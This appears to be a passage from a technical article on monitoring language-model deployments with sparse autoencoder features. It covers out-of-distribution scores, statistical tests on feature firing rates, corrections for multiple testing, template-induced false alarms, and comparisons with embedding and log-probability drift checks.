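An operator who finds unfamiliar prompts can fine-tune the model on them. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with typos into ten equal groups by energy score, fine-tuned a copy of the small GPT-2 on each group and measured how well it predicted new stories with typos. With typos in 80% of words, fine-tuning on any of the four highest-scoring groups gave a final loss about 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring group. The largest improvement over the lowest-scoring group was 1.9% when they sorted the stories by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when they sorted them by entropy.

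These comparisons don't include a random sample of prompts, which is the natural alternative for an operator. The average improvement across all ten energy groups was about 2%, so choosing high-scoring prompts probably gains closer to 1% over choosing at random. The researchers call the gains in Llama "fairly minimal", probably because its training data already contained many typos.

They got larger gains by fine-tuning Llama on pairs of clean passages and error-filled speech transcripts, so that its feature activations on the transcripts moved towards the average for the clean passages. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text. The gap between the two shrank by about one point, so most of the improvement was not specific to transcription errors.

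### A similarity score for image classifiers

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues tested another score, using image classifiers instead of language models. Their method, SAID, trains TopK SAEs on several layers of a classifier and stores the average feature activations for each class, such as a breed of dog. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for the predicted class at each layer, then averages the similarities across layers. A low average marks the image as unfamiliar.

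The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the images of unfamiliar things came from eight other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC (in percent) and the share of unfamiliar images that each method misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The two classifiers are ViT and ResNet-50.

| Method | ViT: AUROC | ViT: missed | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
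| SAID | 92.4 | 26.4% | 89.6 | 30.5% |
| MDS (Mahalanobis distance) | 89.4 | 35.2% | 74.0 | 57.8% |
| VIM | 89.3 | 36.0% | 89.3 | 29.3% |
| RMDS (relative Mahalanobis) | 89.0 | 35.8% | 85.6 | 40.3% |
| SHE | 88.9 | 33.9% | 87.5 | 42.7% |
| KNN (nearest neighbours) | 87.4 | 37.1% | 87.2 | 34.1% |
| MLS (highest logit) | 75.3 | 87.6% | 87.2 | 40.3% |
| EBO (energy of the logits) | 70.8 | 90.5% | 87.1 | 40.0% |

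SAID clearly leads on ViT but is about level with VIM on ResNet-50. Its results also vary widely between datasets. On ViT, it missed 3.5% of handwritten digits but 83.8% of the images in SSB-Hard, a set chosen to resemble ImageNet. Karmacharya and colleagues also tested blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images, and SAID again had the best average on both classifiers. Using middle layers as well as the last one helped on every dataset.

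A chat model has no fixed classes, so an operator would need a substitute such as topics or clusters of past conversations. Nobody has shown that the method would still outperform others with such a substitute.

### Building a monitor for all traffic

Scoring prompts one at a time can miss a change in the mix of ordinary prompts. If questions about tax returns double in April, each one may look normal. To notice the increase, the operator has to compare how often features fire in two periods.

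In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this comparison on collections of documents. They took about 61,500 features from an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, computed the share of documents in which each feature fires, and ranked the features by how much that share differed between two collections. They tested the method on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. A language model rated how well the top five features matched the known difference, with average scores of 0.75 out of 1 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Using language models to find the differences directly cost two to eight times as much.

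The same statistic can drive a monitor:

1. Choose a reference window of normal traffic, long enough to include weekends and other regular changes.
2. For each feature, divide the number of tokens on which it fires by the number of tokens, which gives its firing rate.
3. Compute the same rates for the current window, such as the past day, with the same SAE and thresholds.
4. Test each feature for a difference between the windows.
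5. Correct for the number of tests.
6. Have a person read examples for the features that changed most, grouping features that fire on the same text.

The server can count firings on the GPU and export only the totals, but the last step also needs a sample of conversations. For the fourth step, the usual test divides the change in a feature's rate by its standard error:

Z_i = (r_i,now − r_i,ref) / √(D_i r_i (1 − r_i) (1/n_now + 1/n_ref))

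Here r_i,now and r_i,ref are the firing rates in the two windows, r_i is the rate over both windows combined, and n_now and n_ref are the windows' token counts. D_i corrects for dependence between tokens and equals 1 if all tokens are independent.

### A feature that fires 1,200 times instead of 1,000

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens in a very large reference window, and the current window has a million tokens. The expected count is 1,000. If tokens were independent, the standard deviation would be √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. A count of 1,200 would be more than 6 standard deviations above the expected count, which would almost never happen by chance.

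But tokens aren't independent. A feature for medicines may fire 50 times in one conversation about a prescription and never in the next hundred conversations. For groups of equal size, Kish's design effect gives the resulting increase in variance, as *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains:

D = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here, n̄ is the number of tokens per conversation and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same conversation. With 1,000 tokens per conversation, a correlation of only 0.009 raises the variance tenfold. The standard deviation is then 100, so a count of 1,200 is only 2 standard deviations above the expected count.

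The correlation differs between features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes slow feature states from fast ones, and a feature that stays active over a long stretch of text would have a larger design effect than a feature for a punctuation mark. The operator can estimate the effect by resampling whole conversations, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does for groups of related test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the same purpose. Both methods need counts for each conversation, so totals for the whole server aren't enough.

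Testing more features also produces more false alarms. An operator who tests 32,768 features and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each can expect about 1,640 false alarms in every window. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has to differ by about 4.8 standard deviations, rather than 2, to raise an alarm. The table shows the smallest count that would do so for the example feature.

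| Tokens in current window | Expected count | Alarm if tokens are independent | Alarm if variance is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,152 (+15%) | 1,480 (+48%) |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 10,480 (+5%) | 11,520 (+15%) |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 101,520 (+1.5%) | 104,800 (+5%) |

These counts assume that the reference rate is exact. If the reference window also had only a million tokens, a count of 1,200 would be 4.3 standard deviations too high even with independent tokens, which is not enough to raise an alarm.

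*evalci* also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It is less strict when many features change together. If 100 features pass the test, the threshold for each is a deviation of only about 3.8. This suits a monitor whose alarms go to a person, who can tolerate a few false ones.

Neither correction accounts for repeated testing over time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, the operator should expect about 18 days with false alarms in a year. The test also relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for rare features. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. A feature that fires in ten conversations a day needs a longer window or an exact test.

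The operator could avoid the correlation within conversations by counting each conversation once if the feature fires anywhere in it, but then the rate depends on conversation length. If a feature fires independently on 0.1% of tokens, it appears in 39% of 500-token conversations and 63% of 1,000-token ones. If conversations got longer, thousands of features would seem more common even if the subjects stayed the same.

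### Measuring the size of a change

On a busy server, even tiny changes become statistically significant, so the operator also needs a measure of size. A common one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_j P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ_j Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a single feature, the two outcomes are "fires" and "doesn't fire". A rise from 0.1% to 0.12% of tokens gives a divergence of about 0.0000066, while a rise from 50% to 52% gives about 0.00029. The common feature's divergence is 44 times as high, although its rate rose by only 4%, compared with 20% for the rare feature. Ranking features by divergence alone would therefore put most changes in rare subjects near the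 bottom. A second ranking, by the ratio of the new rate to the old one, is useful for features that have also passed the test.

### Separating changed users from a changed model

Feature activity on live traffic can also shift because the model has changed, for instance if someone deploys a compressed version without telling the monitoring team. To distinguish this from a change in the traffic, the operator can run a fixed set of prompts every day and record the same features.

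| Live traffic | Fixed prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Users or the apps they use |
| Changed | Changed | Model or serving software, possibly users too |
| Same | Changed | Model or serving software, with an effect too small to see in live traffic |
| Same | Same | No detectable change |

Comparing activations on the fixed prompts doesn't require adjusting for differences between users, because each token has an exact counterpart from the day before. If the server processes the prompts without generating text, an unchanged model should give the same activations apart from rounding. If the activations differ by more than that, the operator has two model versions to compare and should check that the SAE still fits.

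Nghiem and colleagues used this kind of control when monitoring fine-tuning. At every checkpoint, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts through the model and a frozen SAE with 256 features. But they averaged the activations over all the prompts before encoding the result. A feature that fires on only one or two prompts could disappear in the average, so a monitor should encode each token first and then average.

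The fixed prompts should go both through the whole application and directly to the model. If only the results from the application change, the cause is probably a new system prompt or template.

### How templates cause false alarms

A new template can change many features even if users ask for the same things. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, October 2026) measured this with 1,000 short prompts and 27 SAEs for eight language models. Mei and Ma altered each prompt in six ways and compared the features active at the same word before and after. For a prompt about Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert, the alterations included putting an unrelated sentence about an office window in front, adding the label "Prompt:", adding an extra comma, and changing Maya's name to Olivia.

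| Alteration | Share of active features that are new |
|---|---|
| Format wrapper | 50% |
| Distracting task added | 49% |
| Irrelevant context added | 46% |
| Instruction about the response added | 45% |
| Extra punctuation | 20% |
| Word replaced | 13% |

Added context and formatting replace nearly half of the active features, while small changes of wording affect far fewer. Many of the changes recur when prompts are altered again in the same way. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features per prompt that moved strongly and in a consistent direction, then tested new alterations of the same kind. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features picked at random from the 400 that had moved most.

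This consistency is a problem for a monitor because a shift in one direction, unlike random variation, doesn't average out as traffic grows. If a popular app starts wrapping every message in a template, more data only makes the alarm stronger. The effect on whole conversations may be smaller than in the table, because the prompts were 5 to 30 words long and the researchers looked at only one position in each.

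For each known template, an operator can run the fixed prompts with and without it and save the list of features that change. If an alarm matches a saved list, that template is probably the cause. It also helps to compute rates separately for each app and to leave out the template's own tokens, although the template still affects feature activity on the user's words.

The prefix cache can cause a similar false alarm, because a recorder attached to the forward pass misses cached tokens. When the engine restarts with an empty cache, it processes shared system prompts again, so their features suddenly seem more common. Counting only the tokens that users wrote avoids this.

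Added context can also affect supervised monitors. Mei and Ma trained two classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts. Under the six alterations, the classifiers' AUROC stayed above 0.90, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions changed.

### Monitoring with embeddings

Companies monitored text for drift before they had SAEs. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the monitoring company Fiddler AI. The system turns each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and groups the reference texts into clusters. It then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of reference and new texts across the clusters. In tests on three datasets, using more than about ten clusters hardly improved detection.

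One customer used the system on searches typed into an online design platform. The system took 500,000 searches as its reference window, then checked another 1.3 million over two and a half months, one day at a time. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English searches. The cause was a change in how the company's software processed those searches, not a change in the users.

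This method doesn't need access to the language model's activations, and it tracks ten numbers instead of tens of thousands. But a large cluster can hide small changes. Suppose a topic grows from 100 to 200 of 100,000 messages, and its cluster normally contains 10,000. If messages are independent, the cluster grows by about one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The count for a feature that fires only on that topic would rise by about ten of its own standard deviations. Features have this advantage only if the SAE has one for the topic, and none of these studies compares the two methods on the same traffic.

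An operator who already knows which topics matter can run fewer tests by using a supervised classifier. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small classifiers on SAE features to label every token of an answer with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. They trained the classifiers on finished text, but the classifiers also worked while Gemma 3 models generated their own answers. Testing seven topic shares instead of 32,768 features lowers the threshold from 4.8 to about 2.7 standard deviations. But the classifier has no label for other topics, so a new subject could go unnoticed. Mallagundla and Patel also matched its performance without an SAE, but only with classifiers several times larger.

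### Checking outputs alone

An operator may not need features for the fixed prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sends a model the same prompt and checks whether the log probabilities of the next token have changed. This method detected changes as small as one fine-tuning step, and a one-token prompt worked almost as well as a longer one. It needs some statistics because the log probabilities vary slightly even when the model is the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also detects changes without access to the model's weights, by comparing its outputs at two times.

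These checks require far less computation than an SAE and also work on models that another company serves. However, they can't detect a change in users, because they don't use user traffic. They also can't identify which concepts are involved when a model changes. An operator could therefore run an output check often and use the SAE on the fixed prompts only when that check raises an alarm.

Tracking the outputs of live traffic, such as answer length or the share of refusals, doesn't show whether a shift comes from the users or the model. If refusals double, the operator still needs fixed prompts to find out which changed.

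### Use in production

No company appears to have published an account of monitoring drift in SAE features on live traffic. The nearest example is Rakuten's filter, which Goodfire helped build, but it uses SAE features to find personal data, not to track changes in traffic. When Mallagundla and Patel reviewed earlier work for their topic monitor in November 2026, they cited that filter but no system that tracks drift in SAE features. Fiddler's system detected drift in production, but with embeddings. An operator who builds a feature monitor today therefore has no published false alarm rate from real traffic to compare it with.
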